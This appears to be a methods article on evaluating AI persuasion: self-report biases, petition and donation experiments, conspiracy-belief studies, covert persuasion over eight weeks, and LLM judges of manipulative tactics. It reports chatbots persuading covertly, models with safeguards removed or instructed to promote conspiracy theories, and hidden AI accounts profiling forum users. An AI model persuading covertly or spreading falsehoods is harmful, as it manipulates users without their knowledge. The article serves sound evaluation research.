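Talk2AI, a study of repeated conversations, measures people's conviction separately from their sense of having been influenced. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, analysed 3,080 conversations between 770 Italian adults and four language models. Each person discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with the same model once a week for four weeks. After every conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how strong their initial arguments were, and also rated how far the conversation had changed their views and how human the model seemed. They then divided a hypothetical €100 between themselves and a charity.

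People who began strongly convinced rarely moved to lower ratings of conviction over the four weeks, but many of them reported moderate or fairly large changes of opinion. Carrillo and colleagues therefore advise treating self-reported change more as a subjective sense of having been influenced than as a measure of lasting change in belief.

People's sense of having been influenced varies greatly from person to person. In a model that gave everyone the same baseline, everything the researchers had recorded about the participants and conversations explained 17% of the variation in self-reported change. Giving each person a separate baseline raised this to 55%. Some people seem to regularly report being influenced, while others regularly deny it. Trust in language models was the strongest predictor, which could mean that trusting people are easier to persuade, or that they are more willing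 to credit an AI with influencing them.

The study can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers describe no control group. They also took the first conviction rating after the first conversation, so they would have missed any change during it. The interface prompted users to question the model's claims in the opening rounds, which may have made them harder to persuade than ordinary users. The paper's title therefore overstates the findings. The data show which people say a chatbot has influenced them, and that those people may keep their original position.

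### How self-reports go wrong

Participants may guess the purpose of a study and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who is asked about a tax after hearing ten minutes of argument for it can easily guess the purpose. She may raise her rating to be helpful, or leave it unchanged to show that she is not easily persuaded. The second reaction is plausible, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion.

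A control conversation about gardening does not rule out demand effects, where participants guess what result the researchers expect and answer accordingly, because it gives no hint of that result. One sign of a demand effect is that opinions move when the question directly follows the persuasive conversation, but not when a seemingly unrelated survey asks the same question the next day. A more direct test is to tell a random half of the participants what result the researchers expect. If this shifts their ratings, other participants' guesses could have shifted theirs too. Evaluators can also ask at the end what people thought the study was about, but they shouldn't drop everyone who guessed correctly, because most of those people will be in the persuasive condition and dropping them would undo the random assignment.

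Asking people about an action can make them more likely to take it. This effect should largely cancel out because people in both conditions answer the same questions, but an evaluator who also plans to record behaviour can leave out the intention question for half of each group.

Ceiling effects arise when people's first ratings are already near the top of the scale. A participant who rates their support for the tax at 97 out of 100 can rise by only 3 points, however good the argument. The signs are many ratings at the top of the scale and an effect that shrinks as first ratings rise. In Talk2AI, answers bunched at 0, 50 and 100, so some people were probably using the slider as a three-way choice. A ceiling might also help explain why the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues tested changed supporters' actions more than their attitudes, because supporters can't show much more support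 on a rating scale but can still sign something.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by choosing topics on which few people have settled views, as Anthropic did, by asking about a more demanding version of the policy, or by randomly assigning the chatbot to argue for or against. Averaging several questions about the same belief also reduces bunching in the ratings. Evaluators who analyse only people whose ratings have room to move should select them by their first rating and compare them with similar people in the control group, because people with unusually low ratings tend to score higher the second time even if nothing has persuaded them.

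Effects also fade, as Chen and colleagues found in their tuition experiment. Some participants may have forgotten what persuaded them, and others may have agreed at first only out of politeness. Researchers can't separate the two with a single follow-up, but several at different intervals show whether the effect is still shrinking or has levelled off and might last.

A follow-up survey depends on people coming back. For Talk2AI, a panel company invited 2,545 people, and 814 completed all four conversations. If people who were annoyed by a chatbot are less likely to return, the chatbot will look more persuasive than it was. The evaluator should report how many people returned from each condition and whether their first ratings differed. When the return rates are very different, the evaluator can check the result by recalculating the effect as if everyone who left the persuasive condition had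 gone back to their first rating.

### When asking is the right method

Asking people for their opinions can reveal effects that counting their actions would miss. In the invented tax study, an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation is 3 rating points, more than two and a half times the adjusted standard error. Suppose instead that the evaluator counts signatures and 30% of the control group signs. The same standardised effect is then about 4.6 percentage points, but the standard error with 500 people per condition is 2.9 points, so the evaluator would probably miss it. The effect on signing may well be smaller still, since behaviour usually moves less than intention. Surveys are also cheap, and an evaluator can ask about many topics without finding a petition or charity for each one.

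Sometimes the outcome of interest is the belief itself. If a chatbot convinces people that a vaccine is dangerous or that an election was rigged, that is a harm even if they never act on it, and asking them measures it more directly than any record of their actions. The evaluator still needs a control group, and a later survey if lasting belief is the concern. For factual beliefs, the evaluator can also pay for correct answers, which gives people a financial reason to report what they believe rather than what they think will please the researchers.

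Ratings of the chatbot are worth collecting for a different purpose, which is to help evaluators spot influence that users may not have noticed. If a randomised comparison shows that a chatbot changed people's opinions, but they say it had no influence on them, the evaluator has a reason to read those conversations. The mismatch would not prove manipulation, since people can also forget where a good argument came from.

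## Observing what users do

To test whether a chatbot changes what people do, an evaluator can give them a chance to act and record the result. Acting usually takes time, effort or money, so people are less likely to act just to be helpful than to give a helpful survey answer. Some may still do so because they know that researchers are watching.

The act also has to be real, because people are generous with imaginary money, as many were in Fan and colleagues' tutorial experiment.

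### Acts and their costs

In the first of their two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recorded four acts, each connected with a real British petition or the organisation behind it. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instead asked people to write a social media post that nobody would publish. The table lists the acts roughly from least to most demanding for the participant. The last column compares a control group with people who had a persuasive conversation.

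| Act | What the researchers recorded | Cost to the participant | Effect in the first petition experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a post | The text, and a rating from 0 to 100 of how likely the person would be to share it | A few minutes, with no consequences | Not included |
| Choosing between charities | Whether money already raised went to the petition's organisation or to GiveWell, a charity evaluator | None, since the money was going to charity anyway | 11.3 points more likely to stay with the organisation |
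| Clicking | Up to 100 clicks, each raising 3 pence for the organisation | Tedious effort | 2.3 more clicks |
| Signing a petition | A completed form on a separate website | A name, an email address and future emails from the organisation | 12.8 points more likely to sign |
| Giving up part of a bonus | The share donated from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4 | Money | 4.9% more of the bonus, or about 8 pence |

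The order of the last two acts is debatable, since some people would rather lose 8 pence than hand over their email address. The effect on clicking is the least certain of the four, because it came partly from a petition about child poverty and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left that petition out.

An evaluator should measure an act that resembles the one they are concerned about. A test in which users redirect charity money gives little evidence of whether a chatbot can talk them into spending their own. Google DeepMind's researchers have used commitment tasks for a similar purpose.

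### The petition experiments

The two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, produced 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Participants rated their support for a petition and for its organisation, talked to a model for about seven minutes, and rated both again. They could then sign the petition. The petitions included calls to reduce the risk of nuclear war, oppose facial recognition and end the suffering of mother pigs. The researchers told the models to persuade people to sign without revealing that aim. The control group talked to a model about a neutral subject, such as recycling or antibiotics.

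Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second experiment used newer models, prompts designed to produce action, and two different causes, so its larger rise doesn't show that models became more persuasive in six months.

In the second experiment, the conversations raised support for the petition by only 0.15 standard deviations. Signing is a yes-or-no outcome, so its standard deviation can't exceed 50 percentage points, and the 19.7-point rise in signing is at least 0.39 standard deviations. The conversations therefore affected behaviour more than attitudes, whereas effects on behaviour are usually smaller than effects on what people say they will do. One likely reason is that the researchers had instructed the models to obtain a signature, which doesn't always require changing anyone's mind.

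### Whether attitude effects predict signing effects

Most earlier studies of AI persuasion measured only attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the conditions that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most, so the earlier studies' comparisons between models or prompts may not predict behaviour. Across the 15 persuasive conditions in the first experiment, which combined five models with three kinds of prompt, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

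With so few conditions, the 95% Fisher intervals are wide, about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first correlation and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Pooling the two gives a correlation of 0.09 with an interval of −0.37 to 0.51, so attitude effects might predict signing effects moderately well or not at all.

The signing effects in the second experiment also spanned only 7.5 points, and some of that spread is due to chance. A test for differences between the strategies gave a statistic of 22.4, compared with an average of about 7 if the strategies were equally effective. By a rough calculation, chance accounts for about a third of the variation in the estimated signing effects. This noise would make a true correlation of 0.5 appear as about 0.4, which makes a moderate relationship harder to find but wouldn't hide a strong one.

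The correlation seems unlikely to be high enough, say 0.8, to make attitudes a good substitute for signing. But the 15 conditions in the first experiment share five models and three prompt types, so the intervals somewhat understate the uncertainty. The results support measuring behaviour directly when behaviour is the concern, but they don't show that attitude and behaviour effects are unrelated.

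### Learning and information

The evidence is firmer that self-reported learning correlates more strongly with effects on support for the petition than with effects on signing it. After the conversation, participants rated how much they had learned from it. Across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, the average rating correlated at 0.87 with effects on support but at −0.15 with effects on signing. The Fisher intervals, about 0.65 to 0.96 and −0.62 to 0.39, don't overlap. In the second experiment, the correlations were almost the same, 0.85 and −0.16, but with eight conditions the intervals are much wider and overlap.

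Hackenburg and colleagues did not plan this analysis before the first experiment, but they preregistered it for the second, so the agreement between the two is reassuring. The correlation of 0.87 may still be inflated, because the learning ratings and the attitude ratings came from the same people and share chance errors. Self-reported learning is a promising way to predict which prompts will change opinions, but neither experiment supports using it to predict signing.

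The researchers also directly compared a prompt telling the model to supply facts and evidence about the issue with other prompts. In the first experiment, it raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200, but the two had almost the same effect on signing (about 12 and 13 points). In the second, the same approach was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for signing.

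Signing rose most when the model could choose from all the other strategies. The next most effective were helping people make a concrete plan for when and how to act, which raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through increasingly specific commitments, which raised it by 20.6. The information strategy still raised signing by 16.2 points. An evaluator who concluded that facts don't lead to action would be wrong about the difference between having the persuasive conversation and not having it, which is the effect a company is most likely to care about.

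### Changing minds and mobilising supporters

Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which wins over people who disagree, from mobilisation, which gets people who already agree to act. Hackenburg and colleagues use this distinction to explain why attitudes moved mainly among non-supporters while signing increased mainly among supporters. A fact about facial recognition may change the mind of someone who had never worried about it, but a supporter may already know the fact and need only a reason to sign today.

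The researchers counted people as prior supporters if they had rated their agreement above 5 on a seven-point scale, which left little room for those ratings to rise. They say a robustness check shows that this ceiling doesn't explain the different patterns for attitudes and behaviour. One reason to expect this is that a ceiling could hide a change in supporters' attitudes but couldn't stop non-supporters from signing.

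If people sign only once their support reaches a threshold, prompts' effects on attitudes could be poorly related to their effects on signing. Suppose the threshold is 6. A prompt full of evidence moves many opponents from 2 to 4, and none of them sign. Another prompt changes no one's rating but gets people who were already at 6 to sign. The first prompt has the larger effect on attitudes but the smaller effect on signing, even though no opponent would sign without a change of attitude.

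A company should therefore not be reassured when a survey shows a small effect on the attitudes of users who already lean towards an action, because the chatbot may still be getting them to do what they had been putting off. The evaluator should ask users whether they support the action before the conversation, and report effects on attitudes and actions separately for supporters and everyone else. The petition experiments' comparison of supporters with others was exploratory, so it needs a separate test.

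### Debaters, fundraisers and real donations

Surveys compare more favourably in the four experiments in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026; previously titled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model.

The first three measured attitudes to British policies on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with a neutral chat, ordinary paid participants moved agreement by 4.7 points and the winners of an online persuasion tournament moved it by 7.2. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3, and the AI models moved it by about 13. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. Some of them later practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their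 place, but their effect rose only to 9.7 points, an increase that chance could explain.

The models' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made the models write at human speed and length. Their replies averaged 55 words instead of 294 and took about a minute and a half to arrive. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the number of these claims accounted for 89% of the variance in persuasive effect, which fits the finding that information drives attitudes.

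For the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a company that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. People talked to a canvasser, to Claude Opus 4.6, or, in the control group, to a model about a non-political subject. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, people gave 6.6 pence more on average after talking to a canvasser (95% interval 1.5 to 11.6) and 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude (16.6 to 26.0). Claude's effect was about three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the estimate for the canvassers is imprecise. The difference of 14.7 pence is much better established (11.3 to 18.1).

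Part of the difference came from more people giving, with the share of donors about 6 percentage points higher for Claude. Donors also gave about 13 pence more each, but that figure compares different groups, because Claude's donors included some people who would not otherwise have given. For a clean randomised comparison, an evaluator should use the average over everyone, including those who gave nothing.

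In an earlier experiment, the models also changed attitudes more than canvassers from a British fundraising company did, by 5.9 points. AI therefore outperformed professional canvassers on both attitudes and donations. This is only one comparison, and the topics and prompts differed, so we can't calculate a correlation from it. But it suggests that surveys may rank persuaders correctly when one is much stronger than the other, even if they can't distinguish between several prompts that all work well.

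The donation prompt also complicates the finding about information, because it instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Those facts are information too, though they differ from facts about the issue itself. Claude had the same prompt in every conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether those facts or something else about the conversations produced the donations.

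Participants also rated how strongly they had experienced seven possible causes of giving, such as emotion or anticipated regret. They gave Claude higher ratings than the canvassers on all seven. These ratings are weak evidence of which cause led people to give, and the researchers note that the ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

### Conspiracy beliefs and willingness to post

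Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers accepted only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory.

A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.7 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The standard version did about as well, with changes of 11.9 and 12.9 points. When the researchers told it to use only accurate claims, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracies but no less effective at refuting them. None of the experiments had a group that received no persuasion, so these figures are changes from before to after the conversation. The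 randomised comparison is between arguing for and against a theory.

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 participants and four newer models, added the social media post. Participants wrote one post before the conversation and another afterwards, and rated how likely they were to share each. Five language models scored how far each post supported or opposed the theory, and their combined judgement of the direction matched a human coder's in 87% of a test sample. The researchers counted a person as willing to post in support if their post supported the theory and they rated their likelihood of sharing it above 50.

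When the chatbots argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by 23.9 points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. When the researchers told them to argue for it, the results depended on whether they complied:

| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it did | Change in belief (points) | Change in willingness to post in support (percentage points) |
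|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | −20.8 |

None of the three increases in willingness to post is statistically significant at the 5% level, although those for Claude and Grok come close. Claude moved belief more when promoting a theory (23.2 points) than when refuting one (17.1), but it had at most a modest effect on people's willingness to promote the theory in public. Surveying belief alone would have made promotion and refutation look about equally consequential.

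The models still rank in the same order on belief and willingness to share, although most of the agreement comes from the gap between GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory, and the other three. Across people, changes in the two measures were moderately correlated, at 0.41 when the chatbot promoted the theory and 0.34 when it argued against it. An evaluator could therefore have used belief to identify GPT-5.2 as the exception, but not to predict how much more the other models would change what people post.

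The likely explanation is caution, since sharing something false can damage a person's reputation in a way that privately believing it can't. Costello and colleagues also found that arguing against a theory changed sharing more than promoting it did, even among people whose belief had not shifted in the direction the chatbot argued. Perhaps some of them had learned that the theory was disputed and no longer wanted to be associated with it.

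David Rand, one of the authors, describes a gap between sharing and belief in Tech Policy Press' *Using AI to Engage People about Conspiracy Beliefs*. In his earlier research, partisanship and identity appeared to influence what people shared much more than truth did, but the pattern was different when researchers asked people to judge accuracy. People in those studies could share things they did not believe. The conspiracy experiment found the reverse, with participants coming to believe things they would not share. Neither sharing nor belief is therefore a good measure of the other.

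The post is the weakest behavioural measure discussed here, because participants didn't publish what they wrote. It combines a writing sample with a stated intention to share, which has the usual problems of self-report. The researchers cite evidence that such intentions are informative about real sharing. They also argue that a wish to please them would have affected belief and sharing alike. That argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since a participant may find it easier to please a researcher by moving a slider than by saying she would share something that would embarrass her in front of her friends.

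### Where behavioural measures fall short

The acts in these experiments take little effort or money. A signature takes a minute, and donations come out of a £1 bonus that participants have not had for long. Someone who gives 20 pence after a chat might not change their diet, vaccination decision or pension on the same chatbot's advice. Researchers also can't ethically let a chatbot talk people into seriously harmful acts, so a company often can't test the outcomes that worry it most. Even when the outcome was only a belief, Costello and colleagues gave everyone the chatbot had been told to mislead a second conversation that corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell below its starting point.

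Participants in the petition experiments were also paid about £12 an hour to talk to a model, whereas an ordinary user can leave at any time. The experiments therefore measure the effect on people who have the conversation. Only field trials can show how many people would have it without being paid, and whether they would respond in the same way.

Most of the experiments record a single choice made immediately after the conversation. In September 2026, about four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues offered its participants another £1 bonus. By then, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations, and the difference between them was 1.4 pence (interval −2.2 to 5.0). In the other experiments, the AI's effect on attitudes had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

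How much it matters whether a persuasive effect lasts depends on the act. A petition signature or charitable donation still counts if the person later loses interest, so an immediate measure records most of the consequence. Dieting and saving require the same choice many times, so the evaluator needs to record behaviour repeatedly. A large effect on the first day could be a very poor predictor of later behaviour.

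Yes-or-no outcomes are also noisy. Suppose that about 40% of people sign after either of two prompts, and an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points between them. The evaluator would need about 9,400 people for each prompt, nearly as many as took part in the whole second petition experiment. Adjusting for support measured beforehand would reduce the number somewhat. Detecting that a prompt raises signing by 20 points compared with no persuasion takes only about a hundred people per group, so a company needs far fewer participants to find out whether its chatbot moves people to act than to rank a dozen versions of it.

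## From paid experiments to ordinary use

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot about an assigned subject. People who use a chatbot for their own purposes choose the subject, and they can skim an argument or close the window. An effect measured in a paid session may therefore poorly predict the effect in ordinary use.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

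The most direct test comes from Joshua Kalla, a political scientist who also worked on the tuition experiment. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups:

- The covert group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic naturally came up, without revealing that it was doing so.
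- The comparison group used the same chatbot without this modification.
- The overt group also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

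The overt effect is about 11 times the covert effect in standard deviations and 21 times in percentage points. The first ratio is more reliable because the covert effect of 1 percentage point is rounded, and could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5.

The covert effect may be zero. If each group had about 1,050 people, the standard error of a difference between two groups would be about 0.04 standard deviations, or 0.026 if the analysis adjusted for earlier attitudes that correlate with later ones at 0.8. The smaller error gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.09. This calculation is rough, and dropouts would widen the interval, but even its upper end is a quarter of the overt effect.

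If the covert chatbot had been tested alone, its small effect might have meant that these participants were unusually stubborn or that nobody changes their mind about this policy. The overt conversation rules out both explanations, because people from the same pool changed their views on the same policy substantially when a chatbot argued with them openly. An evaluator who had run only the overt conversation and used the result to predict the covert chatbot's effect would have overestimated it by a factor of about ten.

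### Exposure, weaker attempts and setting

The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up. If it rarely did, the average of 0.034 combines a few people who heard an argument with many who heard none. Assuming that the chatbot had no effect on people it never argued with, its effect on the others is

effect on exposed users = average effect ÷ share of users exposed

The shares in this table are invented, to show how much the answer depends on them.

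| Share of users the chatbot argued with | Implied effect on those users (standard deviations) | As a share of the overt effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 | 94% |
| 25% | 0.14 | 38% |
| 50% | 0.07 | 19% |
| 100% | 0.034 | 9% |

Low exposure could explain the whole gap if the chatbot argued with about one user in eleven, but if it argued with half of them, its arguments must have been much less effective than the overt conversation.

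Low exposure would also limit how far the result applies to subjects that come up more often. People may go weeks without mentioning a particular economic policy, but they may ask about food, health or shopping every day. In the tutorial experiment, everyone who talked to the hotel agent had come to book a hotel, so the agent could promote a hotel in every conversation.

The covert chatbot's arguments may also have been weaker because they had to pass for ordinary answers, though some evidence suggests that this needn't matter much. In *Just the Facts*, one version of the model could give facts and counterarguments but had no instruction to persuade. It reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.6 points, and its estimated difference from the standard persuasive version was about half a point (95% interval −3.7 to 4.9). Another version, which had to be as brief as possible while still being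 persuasive, wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about a third fewer claims, yet it very probably kept at least half of the standard version's effect. Only the version that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument was clearly weaker.

But 588 words about one subject is still a lot to fit into a reply to a passing question. The models lost their advantage over the coached debaters when they had to write at human speed and length. A covert chatbot that makes only a remark or two is probably even less persuasive.

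Secrecy is unlikely to have weakened the arguments and, if anything, should have helped them, given what *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found about disclosure.

The setting could affect how much a model persuades people, even if its arguments are equally strong. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that paying people to talk to a model secures a degree of "captive attention" that may be missing in ordinary use. A paid participant may read every reply in full because she expects questions about it, while someone who wants a quick answer may stop reading once he finds it.

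Researchers also tend to choose topics on which persuasion works. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* used 60 policy positions from a pool of 688, chosen because they had been especially easy to argue for in an earlier experiment. Even the least persuasive of the 60 was at the 66th percentile of the pool. This made sense for a study of whether disclosure weakens persuasion, but the effects it measured are probably larger than those on the topics users bring up themselves. Choice of topic can't explain Kalla's gap, though, because both of his persuasive conditions concerned the same policy.

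Whether people choose to use a chatbot may affect some outcomes more than others. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day trial in which researchers told participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and sent them daily reminders. Emotional support from AI was better only for people who chose it, but it changed preferences even among people who didn't. Emotional support differs greatly from political argument, so we can't infer from this trial how much of Kalla's gap comes from the setting. The trial does show that assigning people to use a chatbot can give misleading results for one outcome but not for another.

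Kalla's experiment only approximates ordinary use. Participants used a chatbot built for the study, and they may have asked it different things than they ask their usual chatbot.

### Getting people to have the conversation

In the tuition study, fewer than 1% of the people who saw the advertisement had a real conversation with the chatbot. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports a similar rate for Vector Political, a firm that runs AI text conversations for Democratic campaigns. The firm said it had sent over 3 million texts before the 2026 midterm elections, which led to more than 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per hundred texts. The rate per voter could be higher, since some people may have received several texts. The figure also comes from a company that sells the service, and a "conversation" could be anything from one irritated reply to a long discussion.

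In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving of about a quarter to a half is much smaller than one might expect from the price of generating text, because a campaign that uses AI still has to pay to reach voters.

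People may also object to AI outreach itself. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most studies of AI persuasion measure attitude change in people who have no choice about exposure, and don't examine whether those people consider the outreach legitimate. Someone who considers it illegitimate may delete the text message, which a paid experiment would not record.

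The economist Karthik Tadepalli goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). He argues that the effects found in studies don't carry over to the real world, because campaigns and intelligence agencies have the same models and there is no evidence that they have persuaded many people with them. The 2026 midterms fit this argument to some extent. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* the elections, the network analysis firm Graphika found that three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles.

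But the absence of visible effects is good evidence only against enormous effects and weak evidence about smaller ones, because an election has no control group and a real effect could go unnoticed. For example, the 57,000 votes in Chen and colleagues' estimate would be about one for every 2,300 people who saw the advertisement. Much of the AI material in the midterms also consisted of advertisements and social media posts, which do not test how persuasive AI is in conversation.

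A company that already has millions of users can learn more from Kalla's experiment than from the response rate to a text message. The experiment suggests that access to users isn't enough to change their views on a subject they rarely raise.

### How long effects last

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a large British study, recontacted people a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) quotes the researcher David Rand saying that around half remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. His British figure probably refers to the same study, in which case the paper's range is more exact.

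The tuition experiment fits this pattern. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, only about a seventh of the effect on attitudes remained after five to ten months. These results suggest that a one-hour or one-day follow-up would miss most of the fading, and that roughly a third to a half of an effect on political attitudes remains after a month. The studies used different topics and models, so they can't show the exact shape of the decline.

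Fading effects can also change which of two methods looks better. TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?* describes a University of Pennsylvania study of parents deciding about the HPV vaccine. In the first survey, a few minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-4o had raised their intention to vaccinate about as much as standard public health materials did. After 45 days, however, parents who had read the materials were more likely to intend to vaccinate than those who had used the chatbot.

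Fading may also explain part of Kalla's gap. The covert chatbot could have made its arguments at any time during the eight weeks, while the overt conversation came at the end. If people answered the final questions soon after that conversation, the experiment compared a fresh effect with one that had partly worn off. If 40% of an effect survives a month, it fades at a steady rate, and the covert arguments were spread evenly over the eight weeks, an average of about half their effect would have remained at the end. Low exposure and fading together would then explain the whole gap if the chatbot had argued once with about a fifth of users, rather than one in eleven.

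A chatbot that people use every week can also repeat its arguments, and a single paid session can't measure the effect of that repetition. If a user hears an argument once a month, 40% of each effect survives to the next month, and the effects add up, the total eventually settles at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of hearing it once. The real figure could be lower if people tire of the argument, or higher if repetition makes each effect last longer. Kalla's experiment showed no sign of a large build-up over eight weeks, but it barely tested repetition if most users heard the argument once or never.

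### Whether survey experiments overstate the risk

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. Another interpretation is that these experiments correctly measure the effect of one persuasion attempt, but that this effect isn't a forecast for every user. Researchers then have to measure exposure separately and multiply it by the effect, as in the calculation of how many people a chatbot changes.

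The two readings can imply the same total number of people persuaded, but they differ in what an evaluator should do with the results of a paid experiment. Multiplying the measured effect by exposure works only if an attempt has about the same effect in ordinary use as in the paid session. If covert arguments are weak, or if ordinary users barely read them, the resulting estimate will still be too high.

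The distinction also matters for subjects that come up more often. Suppose users raise a subject five times as often as the economic policy in Kalla's study. If low exposure explains his gap, a covert chatbot could have several times the effect he found. If weak arguments explain it, the same increase in exposure would start from a much smaller effect on each person exposed.

An experiment like Kalla's could separate these possibilities by comparing people in the covert group who raised the policy with people in the comparison group who raised it. Selecting people who raised it at least once is fair as long as they did so before the chatbot had argued with them, because until then both groups were using effectively the same chatbot. If exposure is the explanation, the difference between these people should be close to 0.36 standard deviations, minus any fading. If it is far smaller, the arguments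 or the setting must be responsible.

With 100 such people in each group, the standard error would be about 0.085 after adjusting for earlier attitudes. That is precise enough to distinguish an effect of 0.36 from zero, but not from 0.2. A subject that users raise more often would give a better test.

To test whether a small effect in the field comes from weak arguments or from the ordinary setting, researchers could have participants in a paid session ask the covert chatbot about the policy. If it changed their views about as much as an overt conversation does, the setting would be the likelier explanation, but if it hardly changed them, the arguments would be weak.

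A third experiment could measure willingness to have an overt conversation by inviting a random half of a chatbot's users to one, without payment. The researchers would compare everyone they invited, including those who declined, with everyone they didn't. This would measure the effect of making the offer, which is what a campaign needs to know. Comparing only those who accepted with the uninvited group would be misleading, because people who accept may already be more interested or easier to persuade.

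None of this would settle whether covert chatbots can get people to act. Kalla's chatbot argued against people's existing views, and his results concern attitudes. In the petition experiments, the effect on signing was largest among people who already agreed with the cause, so a chatbot that encouraged supporters might influence behaviour more than his figures suggest.

Field tests of covert persuasion are also hard to run ethically, because telling people exactly what the researchers are testing would spoil the test. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines an experiment in which 34 AI-run accounts posted more than 1,500 comments in an online forum over four months. The accounts inferred users' gender, age, ethnicity and politics from their past posts and tailored replies to them. Moderators and users later objected to the hidden automation, the invented identities and the profiling without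 consent. Measuring exposure causes fewer of these problems, since a company can count how often users bring up a subject without trying to change anyone's mind.

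## Scoring what the model writes

Anyone with access to a chatbot can collect its replies and count some feature of them in an afternoon. In one large study, the number of factual claims predicted changes in attitudes fairly well, but in another, the number of manipulative tactics did not.

### From a definition to a score

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Define the feature. Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, define false urgency as pressing someone to act by stressing a deadline or creating a sense of scarcity.
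2. Give the definition and some labelled examples to a second language model, called the judge, and ask it whether each reply contains the feature.
3. Have people label a sample of the replies, and see how often the judge agrees with them.
4. Turn the labels into a score, such as the share of replies with at least one tactic.
5. Compare the scores of several prompts or models with persuasive effects from randomised experiments.

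Some definitions depend on facts that aren't in the text, so a judge that sees only the reply has to guess whether they apply. For example, "The offer ends tonight" is false urgency if the offer will still be available tomorrow, but useful information if it won't.

### Checking the judge against people

For their benchmark of persuasion attempts, Kowal and colleagues had three researchers label a sample of messages as attempts or not, and took the majority answer as correct. A judge based on GPT-4o gave the same answer for 84% of the messages. Some agreement would arise by luck, so they also calculated Cohen's kappa:

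kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.66, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement. Kappa among the human labellers was lower, at 0.57 overall and only 0.15 for harmless factual topics, perhaps because it is hard to say whether a plain statement of fact is an attempt to persuade.

The judge was much worse at grading how strong an attempt was. Kowal and colleagues told GPT-4o to write persuasion at a given intensity and asked the judge to identify the level. It was right 86% of the time with two levels, 58% with three and 2% with a hundred. Some of the errors may have occurred because GPT-4o can't write at a level as specific as 63 out of 100. Either way, the researchers kept to yes-or-no labels.

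Akbulut and colleagues set their judge a harder task, which was to recognise eight manipulative tactics:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning an out-group
- making people doubt their surroundings, including the news media
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The judge was correct on about 95% of the clear examples that outside academics had labelled. It matched people's labels on only 57% of a second set, which was made up of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged.

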